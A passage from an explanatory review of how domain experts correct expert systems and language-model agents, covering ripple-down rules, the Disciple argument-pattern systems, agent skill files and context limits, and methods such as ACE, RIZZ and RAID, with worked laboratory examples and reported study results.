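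Compton replies that the system is never finished. Experts build it while it is in use and correct each new mistake when it appears. This works as long as someone sees the mistake. A laboratory that releases most reports unchecked relies on complaints from doctors and on sampling to find mistakes. RippleDown supports sampling by sending a random share of reports to a person. A wider set of test cases, including ones that the system already gets right, would catch some regressions earlier.

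Another response is to have the system warn people about unfamiliar cases. In work that Richards calls "prudence", Edwards (1996) recorded the values that had appeared with each conclusion. When a new case fell outside that record, the software warned the pathologist that the conclusion might be wrong. The contaminated sample from a patient with kidney failure might trigger such a warning if its calcium were far lower than in earlier kidney cases. The warnings also needed exceptions, for instance to stop the software checking the ovulation field for male patients.

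RippleDown has also moved away from the pure method, in which nobody changes an old rule. Its users can edit the conditions of existing rules, and the software then shows the cornerstone cases the edit would affect. They can also write "case-free" rules, which need no example. These are useful for simple contradictions, such as a billing code on a patient who shouldn't be billed. But they give the expert no real case to compare with others, and that comparison is the method's main safeguard.

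### Current uses

By the time of the 2021 book, laboratories and other customers at over 90 sites had built more than 800 knowledge bases with Pacific Knowledge Systems' software. These knowledge bases produced over 28 million reports a year. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* takes these figures from the company's own documents and discloses that Compton owns a small shareholding in the company. The company now trades as Beamtree, and Abbott and Philips have sold the software under their own names.

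In a rare comparison with other methods, IBM researchers used ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods to clean up Indian street addresses. All four performed similarly on addresses from the area that supplied the training data. The ripple-down rules did much better than the others on addresses from across India, presumably because they reflected a person's understanding of what an address should contain.

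Programmers can also add the method to their own systems. The open-source workflow program YAWL uses it to choose how to handle exceptions in a process, and the YAWL Foundation publishes the code for its rule trees. In Logtalk's *ripple_down_rules* library, each correction produces a new copy of the model and leaves the old one unchanged, so the owner can go back to it. *Implementing Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Object Oriented Design* (2026) presents a version for Python. When two rules conflict, the software prompts the expert for the conditions that distinguish them and places the answer in the tree.

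Ripple-down rules can also correct a system that works completely differently. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using them as a wrapper. The other system's answer is the default, and an expert's rule overrides it when the rule's conditions hold. Researchers have done this with software for finding duplicate invoices and, in 2023, with a machine-learning model for credit risk that had too few examples of some kinds of cases.

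In the same arrangement, a language model could draft the comment on a blood report, and the pathologist's rules would replace the draft in cases of suspected contamination. This should work well when the rules test numbers such as the potassium level. It would be harder with free text, because another program would first have to extract the features that the rules test.

### Rules written by language models

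Recent systems that use a language model to write or revise rules resemble ripple-down rules but don't follow the method. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a language model examines a wrong answer and looks for exceptions to a rule that was too broad. A second step rewrites the rule to include them. The model is instructed to keep the original pattern, but it still produces new text, whereas a ripple-down exception leaves the old rule unchanged.

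*RuleChef* (2026) has a language model act as the human expert and criticise the whole set of rules. It uses another prompt to merge near-duplicate rules and remove harmful ones. Merging reduces repetition, but a merged rule can change the outcome of cases that the original rules handled correctly.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested a system that answers doctors' questions about clinical trials. It simulated expert corrections by giving the system the right values for 299 questions, from which the system wrote 24 small programs for working out values from the trial tables. On 1,201 other questions, the system's F1 score for such values, which combines how many of its answers were right with how many of the right answers it found, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. In a separate test, corrections from only half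 of the trials raised the share of correct values on the other half from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned something more general than the answers it was given.

On 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% after the system reused a rule learned from a neighbouring group of questions. Cornerstone cases might not have prevented this, because the system had been answering the anti-VEGF questions perfectly, so an expert would have had no reason to store one. The researchers now keep each rule with a record of its tests and require an expert's approval, but the expert could notice this problem only if those tests included an anti-VEGF question.

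## Teaching and revising patterns of argument

Ripple-down rules suit judgements that an expert can make in one step, such as choosing the comment for a blood report. Other judgements take several steps. Before deciding that a high potassium result is false, a pathologist might consider how the nurse took the blood, how long the sample sat before testing and whether the patient's heart tracing looks normal. If a system gets one of these steps wrong, the expert can add an exception that replaces the final comment, but the faulty step stays in place and may cause other mistakes.

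Disciple, a family of systems from Gheorghe Tecuci's group, lets an expert teach and correct the steps of an argument. *Disciple Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2016) traces the method back to Tecuci's 1988 doctoral thesis and lists uses ranging from planning how to manufacture loudspeakers to checking whether financial firms comply with regulations.

### Turning one explained example into a rule

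In *Instructing a Cognitive Agent to Perform Sensemaking in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2020), an intelligence analyst teaches an agent called MASH to judge whether a country is producing weapons of mass destruction. In the training example, the imaginary country of Bogustan has almost finished a chemical plant, and a sensor has picked up heat there. The teaching has five steps:

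1. The expert poses the problem, which is whether Bogustan is making chemical weapons at the plant.
2. The expert breaks this claim into smaller ones. One is that Bogustan has a national security reason to want the weapons, because it believes it needs them against a threat from Halifaza.
3. The expert explains why the step holds by selecting a fact from the ontology, "Bogustan has as enemy Halifaza".
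4. The software turns the step into a rule. It replaces Bogustan, Halifaza, the weapons and the date with variables, then works out what kinds of thing each variable may stand for.
5. The software applies the rule to a new case, and the expert accepts or rejects the result.

A single example can't show how far the expert's reasoning extends, so in step 4 the software stores two versions of the conditions. The cautious version generalises as little as possible, so Bogustan becomes "a country". The broad version generalises as far as the ontology allows. The ontology allows any "actor" to have an enemy, so Bogustan becomes "an actor", a wider class than countries. The cautious version may miss cases where the reasoning holds, while the broad one may apply it where it doesn't.

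Later cases narrow the gap. Suppose a pathologist teaches the laboratory's system that a sample's potassium is false because the nurse filled a potassium EDTA tube just before it. The ontology divides tube additives into potassium salts, sodium salts and others. Two more cases then come in:

| Additive in the earlier tube | Pathologist's verdict on the step | Cautious version afterwards | Broad version afterwards |
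|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium EDTA | Taught as the first example | Potassium EDTA | Any additive |
| Potassium oxalate | Right | Any potassium salt | Any additive |
| Sodium citrate | Wrong, because citrate tubes add sodium | Any potassium salt | Any potassium salt |

The software widens the cautious version to include the new case when the pathologist accepts a step, and narrows the broad version to exclude the case when the pathologist rejects one. In this example the two versions become identical after three cases, but a rule with several variables would usually need more.

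The result depends heavily on the ontology. EDTA, oxalate and citrate all stop blood from clotting. If the ontology listed them only as "anticoagulants", it would have no class that included EDTA and oxalate but not citrate. The software couldn't turn the pathologist's correct verdicts into a clean rule until someone added the class "potassium salt".

Most machine learning compares large numbers of examples to find which features matter. Tecuci and colleagues argue that such large sets of examples don't exist for intelligence analysis and would be very hard to create. In Disciple, the expert points to the relevant feature directly, so the software can form a rule from one case. An expert using ripple-down rules also picks out features, but the software uses them exactly as chosen. Disciple replaces them with classes, so a single explanation, whether right or wrong, can affect many more cases.

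Step 3 is the hardest for an expert. *User-Agent Interactions in Mixed-Initiative Learning* (Marcu, Boicu and Tecuci, 2001) gives the example of an army unit that has to cross a river where the bridge is down. The expert recommends a fixed military bridge because it is strong enough and the gap is only 12 metres. The software needs this reasoning as a set of comparisons. The unit's heaviest wheeled vehicles weigh 20 tons and its heaviest tracked vehicles weigh 40 tons, both below the 70 tons the bridge can carry, and the 12-metre gap is shorter than the 17 metres it can span.

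Marcu and colleagues say that an expert can understand such statements in the system's formal language but can't write them. To write them, the expert would have to know the language and the names of possibly thousands of concepts. The software therefore searches the ontology for possible explanations, partly by looking at explanations in similar rules, and the expert chooses the correct ones. The expert can also give a hint by clicking on an object in the example.

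Choosing from a list is easier than writing, but the expert can easily leave out something that seems obvious. If the expert selected the weight comparisons but forgot the gap comparison, the rule could recommend the bridge for a river it cannot span. The group later added tools that prompt the expert for missing explanations.

### Correcting a step

After training MASH on Bogustan, the researchers tried it on a second imaginary country, Shamland, which was suspected of wanting nuclear weapons. MASH automatically built the argument, including the step about national security, but the analyst judged that step incomplete because Shamland also wanted political dominance over a country called Agressia.

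The analyst selected the fact "Shamland seeks political dominance over Agressia", and the software added it to the rule as an "except when" condition, so the rule no longer applied to Shamland. Narrowing the class of countries would not have helped, since Shamland and Bogustan are both countries. The analyst also added the missing reason to the argument, and the software formed a new rule from it for actors that seek dominance over others.

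The demonstration on Bogustan had produced 24 rules. MASH applied 20 of them correctly to Shamland and four incorrectly, and it learned four new rules from the corrections. About one rule in six therefore needed repair when first applied to a new case. One invented case in a simulated setting can't establish an error rate, but the count is useful because the researchers made it before the expert had corrected anything.

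Some corrections are harder to interpret. Suppose the pathologist opens an argument about a high potassium result and adds a step to check how long the sample waited, because blood cells leak potassium when a sample stands too long. This step may belong in every argument that the rule produces, or only in those about samples from distant clinics. To find out immediately, the software would have to take the pathologist back through all the earlier correct arguments that the rule produced.

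Boicu, Tecuci and Boicu (2006), in *Lazy Rule Refinement by Knowledge-Based Agents*, consider such a check disruptive and sometimes impossible. In their method, the software collects more examples as people use the system before it either changes the old rule or creates a separate one. In the laboratory, that decision would depend on whether the pathologist also wanted the waiting-time step in later arguments.

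This saves the expert time but delays the check. Ripple-down rules compare a correction with a stored case before it takes effect, while postponed refinement leaves a period when nobody has settled how widely an edit applies. Postponed refinement also relies on experts continuing to read the arguments, because otherwise the software gets no more examples for deciding this.

### How an evidence network reaches a conclusion

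Breaking a claim into smaller claims eventually leads to ones that evidence can settle. The result is an evidence network, a diagram that connects each piece of evidence to the claims above it. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore drew such diagrams about a century ago to show how evidence supports or undermines a case in court.

Each claim can have supporting and opposing arguments. For the claim that EDTA contaminated a sample, one supporting argument might be that the nurse filled the EDTA tube first. An opposing argument might be that the patient's heart tracing has changes typical of a truly high potassium.

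The expert, or a stored pattern, rates each piece of evidence for credibility, the probability that the evidence is true, and relevance, the probability that the claim is true if the evidence is. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a source who reports that a sect has a member with a chemistry degree. The source has been accurate before, so the report's credibility is "very likely". Its relevance to the claim that the sect has the expertise to make chemical weapons is only "likely", because a first degree in chemistry teaches only the basics.

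The ratings come from a scale of seven steps. The lowest, "lacking support", covers any probability up to 50%. Above it come "barely likely" (up to 55%), "likely" (up to 70%), "more than likely" (up to 80%), "very likely" (up to 95%) and "almost certain" (up to 99%). Only a probability of 100% counts as "certain". The software combines the ratings with simple rules:

```
force of one item of evidence     = the lower of its credibility and its relevance
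support from several items        = the highest of their forces
claim that needs all its parts    = the lowest of the parts' probabilities
```

The report about the chemist therefore has a force of "likely". A report has little force if it is either barely relevant to the claim or not believable, even if it rates highly on the other measure. If there is also opposing evidence, the software balances the force of that evidence against the force of the supporting evidence.

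Tecuci and colleagues describe a standard pattern of argument, with its own network, for judging the credibility of an eyewitness account. It depends on the witness's competence, truthfulness and accuracy. The account can be rated as high as "certain" if there is evidence of all three, "likely" if there is evidence of only competence and truthfulness, and "barely likely" if there is evidence of only truthfulness. Many arguments can share this pattern, so changing one of its ratings could affect every conclusion that relies on an eyewitness account.

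The developers chose this arithmetic partly because people can follow it. They also argue that no single theory of probability deals well with evidence that may be incomplete, inconclusive, ambiguous, contradictory and unreliable all at once. Their method combines ideas from two theories.

Taking the lowest or highest rating has a considerable drawback, because agreement between sources adds no support. If one "likely" report supports a claim, nine more independent "likely" reports leave the support at "likely", whereas under ordinary probability theory they would usually make the claim more probable. The software also ignores all the other ratings, so an expert can change an ignored rating without changing any conclusion.

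### An edit that has no effect until later

Suppose the laboratory stores a pattern for the claim "EDTA contaminated this sample", which the system uses when potassium is high and calcium is low. One supporting argument is that the nurse filled the EDTA tube first. The pattern gives this argument a relevance of "likely", because the wrong order doesn't always cause contamination and the patient may have kidney failure. So far the evidence has always been the nurse's recollection, with a credibility of "likely".

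After a run of contaminated samples, a pathologist mistakenly raises the relevance from "likely" to "certain". The force of the evidence stays at "likely" because it is the lower of two ratings, and the other is still "likely". A colleague reruns every stored case and finds that no conclusion has changed, so the edit appears harmless.

Months later, the hospital buys scanners that record when each tube is filled. The laboratory rates these records "almost certain". The new relevance gives a scanner record a force of "almost certain", where the old one would have given it "likely". If the system withholds potassium results once contamination is "very likely", it will withhold a true and dangerous result for a patient with kidney failure whose nurse happened to fill the EDTA tube first.

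The scanner records are accurate, and the faulty edit is months old. The staff may still blame the scanners, since the trouble began when the scanners arrived.

A stronger second item can hide the edit even after a more credible source appears. Some laboratories can measure EDTA in a sample directly. Suppose a positive test supports the contamination claim with a force of "almost certain":

| Supporting evidence | Force of the tube-order evidence, before and after the edit | Combined support, before and after the edit |
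|---|---|---|
| Nurse's recollection | Likely, likely | Likely, likely |
| Scanner record and positive EDTA test | Likely, almost certain | Almost certain, almost certain |
| Scanner record alone | Likely, almost certain | Likely, almost certain |

In the second row, the edit has changed the force of the tube-order evidence, but the conclusion stays the same because the software takes the highest force, which the EDTA test already supplied. The mistake shows only in a case with a scanner record and no EDTA test. If the laboratory tests every suspicious sample for EDTA on weekdays but not at weekends, the first wrong conclusion will come on a weekend.

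A weak claim elsewhere in the argument can also hide the effect of an edit. Before advising a repeat sample, the system might have to show that the sample is contaminated and that the patient can safely wait. If the second claim is only "barely likely", the conclusion stays at "barely likely" even if an edit raises the first to "almost certain".

The number of stored cases is therefore a poor guide to how well they test an edit. Even a thousand cases would fail to reveal this problem if they all relied on a nurse's memory. The pathologist could find it in a minute by setting the credibility of the tube-order evidence to "certain", removing the other evidence and comparing the conclusions. Cogent, an assistant for intelligence analysts from the same group, already lets people change an assumption and see the effect on the conclusion.

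Automatic warnings are less likely to help. Boicu and colleagues describe a checker that warns users when a claim has only supporting arguments and evidence, a possible sign of confirmation bias. It can also detect signs that someone has settled for the first plausible answer or ignored missing evidence. A relevance rating that is too high could pass all these checks, because the argument would still be balanced and complete.

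### The 2003 experiment

The most detailed test of whether experts can teach Disciple took place at the US Army War College in spring 2003. The experts, officers on a course about military uses of AI, taught the system to judge whether a leader was a "center of gravity", the military theorist Clausewitz's term for the main source of a force's strength. To qualify, a leader must meet several conditions, such as staying informed, having support and being irreplaceable.

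According to George Mason University, the system started with 432 concepts and features, and 18 rules for identifying leaders as candidates. All the experts then worked through the example of Saddam Hussein with a knowledge engineer, who added 37 more concepts and features based on what they identified.

The 13 experts split into five teams, each with its own copy of the system. Each team taught its copy one or two of the tests, using the 2003 Iraq war, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the "war on terror". Teaching took each team 5 hours and 28 minutes on average, including time to describe the conflicts, explain the reasoning and refine the rules. The teams produced about 3.5 rules an hour.

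Seventeen minutes is quick, given that the officers weren't knowledge engineers. RippleDown's users needed only 77 seconds per rule, but that figure left out the time they spent finding mistakes, and a step in a strategic argument is harder to explain than a comment on a blood test.

A knowledge engineer then merged the five knowledge bases, which together held 99 new rules. The engineer changed about one rule in six before the merged system was tested, deleting 4 and refining 12. Most of these changes removed repetition or narrowed rules that were too general.

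The teams ran the merged system on a new case, North Korea in 2003, and rated 98.15% of its reasoning steps correct. This is a good result, but each team judged only the steps that concerned the tests it had taught, so the officers were in effect marking their own work after an engineer had corrected it. If a team had a mistaken view of what makes a leader irreplaceable, it would have taught that view and then approved it.

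The figure also applies to single steps, and one wrong step can make a long argument fail. If an argument had 20 steps and each had an independent 98.15% chance of being right, all 20 would be right about 69% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide.

The university also asked the 38 officers who took the course between 2001 and 2003 whether they agreed that an expert can use Disciple to build an agent "with limited assistance from a knowledge engineer". Ten strongly agreed, 20 agreed, seven were neutral and one disagreed. Their opinion carries some weight because they had used the system, but the survey measured their confidence in the method and not the quality of what they had built.

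### The engineer's remaining work

The survey's statement already assumes some help from an engineer, and the project's final report goes further, stating that "the knowledge engineer still has a critical role to play". The engineer has to make sure the ontology is fairly complete and correct, and draw up a general model of how experts in the field break down their problems. Even with this model and the freedom to use ordinary language, the experts found it hard to express their reasoning.

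According to the report, the project concentrated on building a first knowledge base and left most of the work of refining, validating and maintaining experts' knowledge for the future. The 2003 results are therefore better evidence that experts can teach a new system than that they can safely edit one already in use.

Seventeen years later, the MASH paper still described teaching with "limited support from a knowledge engineer". This fits the group's 2019 aim of refinement without software development, because building an ontology and merging rules aren't programming. But an organisation would still need a specialist to add missing classes such as "potassium salt" and to notice that two experts had taught overlapping rules.

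### The cybersecurity trial

The work on CAAPT, a cybersecurity agent that Tecuci's group tested on simulated malicious software, comes closer to testing repeated editing. CAAPT is designed to detect advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced, often state-backed groups that break into a network and adapt as defenders respond. Each sign of such a group is weak, so experienced analysts usually have to combine the signs by hand.

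The researchers used isolated virtual machines to simulate infections by malware from a group known as APT1. They followed part of the malware's evolution, from a program called Auriga through Bangat and Seasalt to Kurton, with variants of each. The expert could therefore teach the agent about one program and see how much more teaching the next one required.

Tecuci and colleagues don't report how many hours or rules each later program required. They also don't report whether the agent could still detect Auriga after learning about Kurton, which would have shown whether the later teaching caused regressions.

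An agent in a real security centre also depends on other software. *Integrating Collaborative Cognitive Assistants into Cybersecurity Operations Centers* (Meckl, Tecuci and colleagues) describes how to select the programs that collect evidence for the agent and how to generate the triggers that start an investigation. An expert might teach the agent to look for a certain kind of network traffic, but this would be little use if no program could collect that evidence. A programmer would probably have to add one.

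### Combining argument patterns with language models

The project's final report, published in 2004, predicted that Disciple would benefit greatly from better processing of ordinary language, which language models now provide. The group seems to have published little on combining Disciple with language models. The newest entries in the Learning Agents Center's *Publications* date from 2024, and none of the titles mentions language models.

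Related work has begun in cybersecurity. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (2025) proposes language-model agents that learn from human analysts while working with them. The agents are meant to capture tacit knowledge, which people use without stating it. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) report lessons from a preliminary case study of this approach with a real security centre.

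This goal differs from Disciple's. An expert teaching Disciple states the reason for each step, and a colleague can later read the rule and disagree with it. If an agent learns an analyst's habits without recording the reasons, another expert may have nothing specific to correct.

The two approaches could still work together. A language model could read a nurse's note and extract the order of the tubes, or turn a pathologist's spoken explanation into candidate facts from the ontology. The pattern would stay in a form experts can read, and ordinary software would combine the ratings. This would remove much of the labour that made Disciple hard to use.

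The ratings would be the weak point, because a language model might rate the credibility of the same note "likely" on one run and "very likely" on the next. This made no difference while the relevance of the tube order was "likely", because the force could not rise above "likely". Once the pathologist has raised the relevance to "certain", the force changes with the model's credibility rating, so the system may withhold a patient's potassium result on one run and release it on another.

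## Editing the instructions and documents of a language-model agent

Ripple-down rules and argument patterns depend on software that applies them exactly as stored. A language-model agent takes ordinary text instead. The pathologist can save "Check the calcium before blaming the kidneys" in a text file, without choosing conditions from a list or adding classes to an ontology. But the sentence changes an answer only if the agent's software gives it to the model at the right moment and the model acts on it as the pathologist meant.

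### From a saved sentence to a changed answer

Suppose the laboratory's agent has a skill for high potassium results, and the pathologist has just added step 2:

```
name: potassium-comments
description: How to comment on a high potassium result.

1. Compare the potassium with the patient's earlier results.
2. Check the calcium before blaming the kidneys.
3. If a doctor asks how EDTA affects other tests, open edta.md.
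```

The first risk is that the pathologist saves the file where another skill overrides it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, an organisation, a user and a project can each have their own skills. If two skills share a name, the organisation's replaces the user's, and the user's replaces the project's. So if the hospital already has a skill called "potassium-comments" for all its staff, the pathologist's personal version has no effect.

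The next risk is the description, because the model uses it to decide whether to open the skill. Claude Code cuts the description off at 1,536 characters, so any later text can't influence the decision. A doctor might send in a report on a contaminated sample and ask why the calcium is so low. The file on EDTA would answer the question, but the description mentions only potassium, so the model may never open the file.

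The model also has to decide whether to open extra files such as edta.md. In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF documents, a user wants the text of a document, so the model reads the main instructions but doesn't open the file on filling in forms. This saves space, but the model has to judge which files it needs from the main file's brief descriptions of them.

Once the model has opened a skill, the text stays in that conversation and Claude Code doesn't read the file again on later turns. If the pathologist corrects step 2 after a colleague's agent has opened the skill, that agent keeps following the old wording until someone calls up the skill again.

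Long conversations cause a different problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and puts back the first 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) of each skill, which is somewhat under 4,000 words. All the skills together get at most 25,000 tokens, starting with the most recent. A sentence near the end of a long skill can therefore drop out partway through a task, and an older skill can disappear completely. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, describes other software that makes room by deleting material from the model's input according to fixed rules.

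An instruction that reaches the model may not determine what it does, because other instructions and the model's training also affect its behavior. Adding a skill can make an agent fail at tasks it used to manage. According to Anthropic, when a skill seems to stop working, its text is usually still present and the model is taking another approach. Anthropic suggests firmer wording or a "hook", a small program that runs at a fixed point whatever the model does. But most experts would need a programmer to write a hook, so they again depend on programmers when they need a step to happen every time.

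Finally, the model may misread the sentence. The pathologist writes "Check the calcium" to mean that a very low calcium suggests contamination. The model could confirm that the report includes a calcium result and then blame the kidneys anyway. The pathologist can easily leave out what a low calcium implies because they know it so well.

Some text changes before it reaches the model. According to Anthropic's guide to writing skills, two of the company's products can treat the "$5" in "$5,000" as a placeholder and replace it with a word the user has typed. A lawyer who writes a rule for claims above $5,000 would have no reason to expect this.

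The model receives sentences from a document collection through a search instead, which usually returns separate passages, so a passage can arrive without the sentence that limits it. For example, the laboratory's guidance might say that high potassium with low calcium suggests contamination, then make an exception for kidney failure in the next paragraph. A search that returns only the first paragraph recreates the pathologist's original mistake, even though the guidance is correct.

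### Tools for people who don't program

Anthropic's *What are skills?* says that users don't have to be technical to create a skill. They can describe a task, and Claude will write the file. The guide to writing skills recommends them for tasks where people keep making the same corrections. Instructions that apply to every conversation belong in a project's instructions or the user's personal preferences. A skill can't fetch live data such as today's blood results, which require a separate connection to the laboratory's system.

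Users can write the instructions as plain paragraphs, but must upload the skill as a compressed folder whose name matches the name inside the file. If they compress the file without its folder, Claude doesn't recognise it as a skill. The guide notes that trying a few requests shows whether the skill loads, but not whether it improves the answers. It recommends trying a real request after every significant edit.

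People can also save corrections as they work. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill during a task. ChatGPT and Claude also keep facts from earlier conversations as "memories". *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* (Wolter, Haag and colleagues, 2026) points out that these memories capture what people state about themselves, such as a preference about commas, but not their unstated knowledge.

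Socratic, an open-source prototype, uses conversation to draw out more of an expert's knowledge. *Teach Your Agents What You Know (Part 1)*, by its developer (kevins981, 2025), argues that searching documents works well for looking up facts but less well when the hard part is applying them. The expert discusses a topic with an agent, which proposes changes to a set of plain text files. The agent also looks for gaps and contradictions in the files and asks the expert about them. The expert approves every change. The developer reports that the method raised an airline customer service agent's success rate on a standard test by 10–17%.

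Some organisations still put an engineer between the expert and the system. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) interviewed two experts at Siemens about charts of simulation results. They turned the strict rules into program code and put the design advice into the model's instructions. The agent's charts scored 2.60 out of 3 on average, against 0.85 for a simpler version without the experts' rules. But the experts would need a programmer to change any rule in the code.

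### Rewriting the whole text or changing one entry

After a year of corrections, the laboratory's guidance may be long and repetitive. Having a language model rewrite the whole text to add the latest correction and tidy it up can make the agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was learning to use everyday applications such as email, with a language model rewriting its notes after each task. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no notes.

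The researchers call this context collapse. The example is a single case from an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, but the risk applies to any model that rewrites a long text in full. In a milder form, the text gradually drifts towards short, general advice. For example, a paragraph on potassium, calcium and EDTA might become "Consider whether the sample is sound", which is much less useful.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, agentic context engineering or ACE, stores the notes as separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. The method divides the work into four steps:

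1. The agent attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The same model, with different instructions, examines the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
3. A third set of instructions has the model turn these lessons into a few new or changed entries.
4. Ordinary software adds them to the list and leaves the other entries as they were.

The fourth step prevents a collapse because the language model never rewrites the whole list. The researchers tested ACE with full rewrites and with changes to individual entries, using one part of the same benchmark. The agent averaged 53.3% across two measures of success without any notes, 56.9% when the model rewrote all its notes, and 70.3% when it changed individual entries. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%.

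Individual entries also suit a human editor. The pathologist can find the entry on EDTA, change it and compare the old line with the new one. If the whole text is rewritten, every sentence may have changed slightly, so a colleague would have to read all of it to see what the correction did.

ACE's software removes entries that mean nearly the same thing as another entry in the list. This could be dangerous in a laboratory, where "potassium is high and calcium is low" and "potassium is high, calcium is low and creatinine is high" look very similar but call for opposite comments. An owner could have the software propose such deletions instead of making them.

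No experts took part in these experiments. The agent learned from the results of its own attempts, so the quality of its lessons depended on that feedback. On a task of labelling financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned as it worked without being given the correct answers. The researchers also had a model add deliberately harmful advice. Accuracy still reached 76.1% when the model did this at one step in five, and fell below the starting level only when it did so at every step.

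These results are reassuring about occasional bad entries, but they are averages over many kinds of question. A bad entry about potassium might barely affect the laboratory's overall accuracy but still spoil most of its comments on potassium.

### Separate playbooks for separate tasks

A list of entries can also grow too long. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) tested ACE on a series of very different tasks, from mathematics to summarising meetings. ACE's notes, or "playbook", eventually overflowed the model's 200,000-token context window. The average score dropped to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.64 for the same model without a playbook. A stricter limit on the playbook's length might have prevented this. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with limits of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, accuracy barely changed.

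The researchers' own system, RIZZ, keeps a separate playbook for each family of tasks. A language model labels each request by task type and subject. Software then sends the request to the matching playbook or starts a new one. After the agent answers, an automatic checker scores the result. RIZZ saves an example only if it scores well enough, and it records mistakes separately. RIZZ scored 0.71 on the tasks at which ACE had failed.

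Most of that gain probably came from the advice in the playbooks rather than from keeping them separate. In a smaller test with another model, removing the advice lowered the score by 6.6 percentage points, while merging all the playbooks into one lowered it by 2.0. Splitting the playbooks too finely hurt performance. Questions about data science code ended up in about forty small playbooks, most with fewer than ten examples, and RIZZ did worse on these questions than the model with no playbook.

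If the laboratory used separate playbooks, a correction about potassium would not affect comments on glucose. But EDTA also lowers magnesium, and the agent might not apply a correction in the potassium playbook to a question about magnesium. RIZZ partly avoids this problem by letting the agent use advice from other playbooks, while keeping examples of mistakes in their own playbooks. The laboratory would find RIZZ's automatic checker harder to copy, because a benchmark comes with correct answers, while a laboratory may not learn whether a comment was right until a second blood sample arrives, if at all.

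### Spreading one correction to related entries

Sometimes an expert wants a correction to one entry to apply to every other entry with the same mistake. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) describes RAID, a system built at Bosch for a dictionary of semiconductor tests. Engineers name each test by joining short codes. A language model drafted the test descriptions and made mistakes. If it described the code GLS1 as "glass layer 1" instead of "high-precision glass layer", the mistake appears in the description of every test whose name contains GLS1.

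Before building RAID, the researchers consulted six experts. The experts preferred to correct the description of a whole test instead of looking up the code responsible. They liked the idea of spreading a correction but worried that the system would spread it too far based on one guess about what they meant.

The finished system works in three stages:

1. **Inferring the intent.** After an expert saves a correction, a language model compares the old and new descriptions. It decides whether the expert fixed a wrong meaning, made a vague description more precise, or only changed the wording. It also works out which code the correction concerns.
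2. **Planning the spread.** The model proposes a new definition for the code, a search for other tests that contain it, and an instruction for rewriting their descriptions.
3. **Asking for approval.** The expert sees the plan as a series of cards and has to approve each one before the next becomes active. The expert can change the definition or the search, and then accepts or rejects the rewritten descriptions.

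The researchers tested the first two stages and the rewriting on a public dictionary of drug names. One language model wrote descriptions of the ingredients, and another put errors into 240 of them. The researchers then gave RAID each correction as if an expert had made it. RAID correctly identified the intent in 239 cases (99.6%).

Of the 240 corrections, 160 should have spread to other entries. RAID misclassified one of these as a change of wording and didn't spread it. The other 159 reached every entry they should have, and 153 of them reached nothing else. The remaining six produced 139 false matches because the search also matched the ingredient's name inside other names. RAID then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct.

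In the worst case, the search for a correction to tretinoin also found 43 entries for isotretinoin, a different drug, and RAID rewrote 42 of them. A correction to citalopram wrongly matched eight entries for escitalopram and spoiled all of them. A correction to rutin, a plant compound, matched 28 entries for cancer drugs such as ibrutinib, although RAID left most of them unchanged. A later check on whether each entry needed rewriting caught all the false matches for only one of the six corrections.

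RAID interpreted the expert's requests correctly in all six cases, so the 99.6% does not measure the damage. The damage came from an ordinary text search, and searching for whole ingredient names would probably prevent most of it. The laboratory could easily make the same mistake. For example, a correction about "calcium" might spread to entries on "calcium channel blockers", which are blood pressure drugs.

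The simulation left out the expert's approval, so these are all the changes RAID would have proposed, including any a pharmacist would have rejected. A pharmacist would probably notice isotretinoin in a list of results for tretinoin. On the other hand, the simulated corrections were unusually clear. Each addressed a known error with one known cause, while a real expert may fix a fact, adjust the tone and add a detail in the same edit.

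The researchers also tried RAID with four experts, each with more than three years' experience analysing semiconductor tests. After a ten-minute introduction, each expert made at least two corrections to Bosch's own data and dealt with the proposed changes. On average, they gave the system 3.75 out of 5 for usability and 4 for how well it inferred their intent.

The participants' comments are more informative than their scores. Before approving a change, they wanted to know how much it would affect, but the screen showed little more than a count of the affected tests. They found it slow to review proposed changes one at a time, even when all of them were right. They also wanted to correct individual rewrites, which the prototype didn't let them do directly. Some wanted a correction to GLS1 to make the prototype check GLS2 and GLS3 as well, which would save more work but depend on a second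 guess by the system. Four people making a few corrections each can't show how often experts would approve a bad change.

### Learning from changes to drafts

Experts using RAID know that an edit may change the knowledge base, but those using Seedentia, a system by Wolter and colleagues, may not realize that their changes to one draft affect later ones. Seedentia stores the first and final versions of each text. A language model compares them and writes up to three general statements about what the expert seems to know or prefer. Seedentia adds these statements to the model's instructions for later drafts, including drafts for other people.

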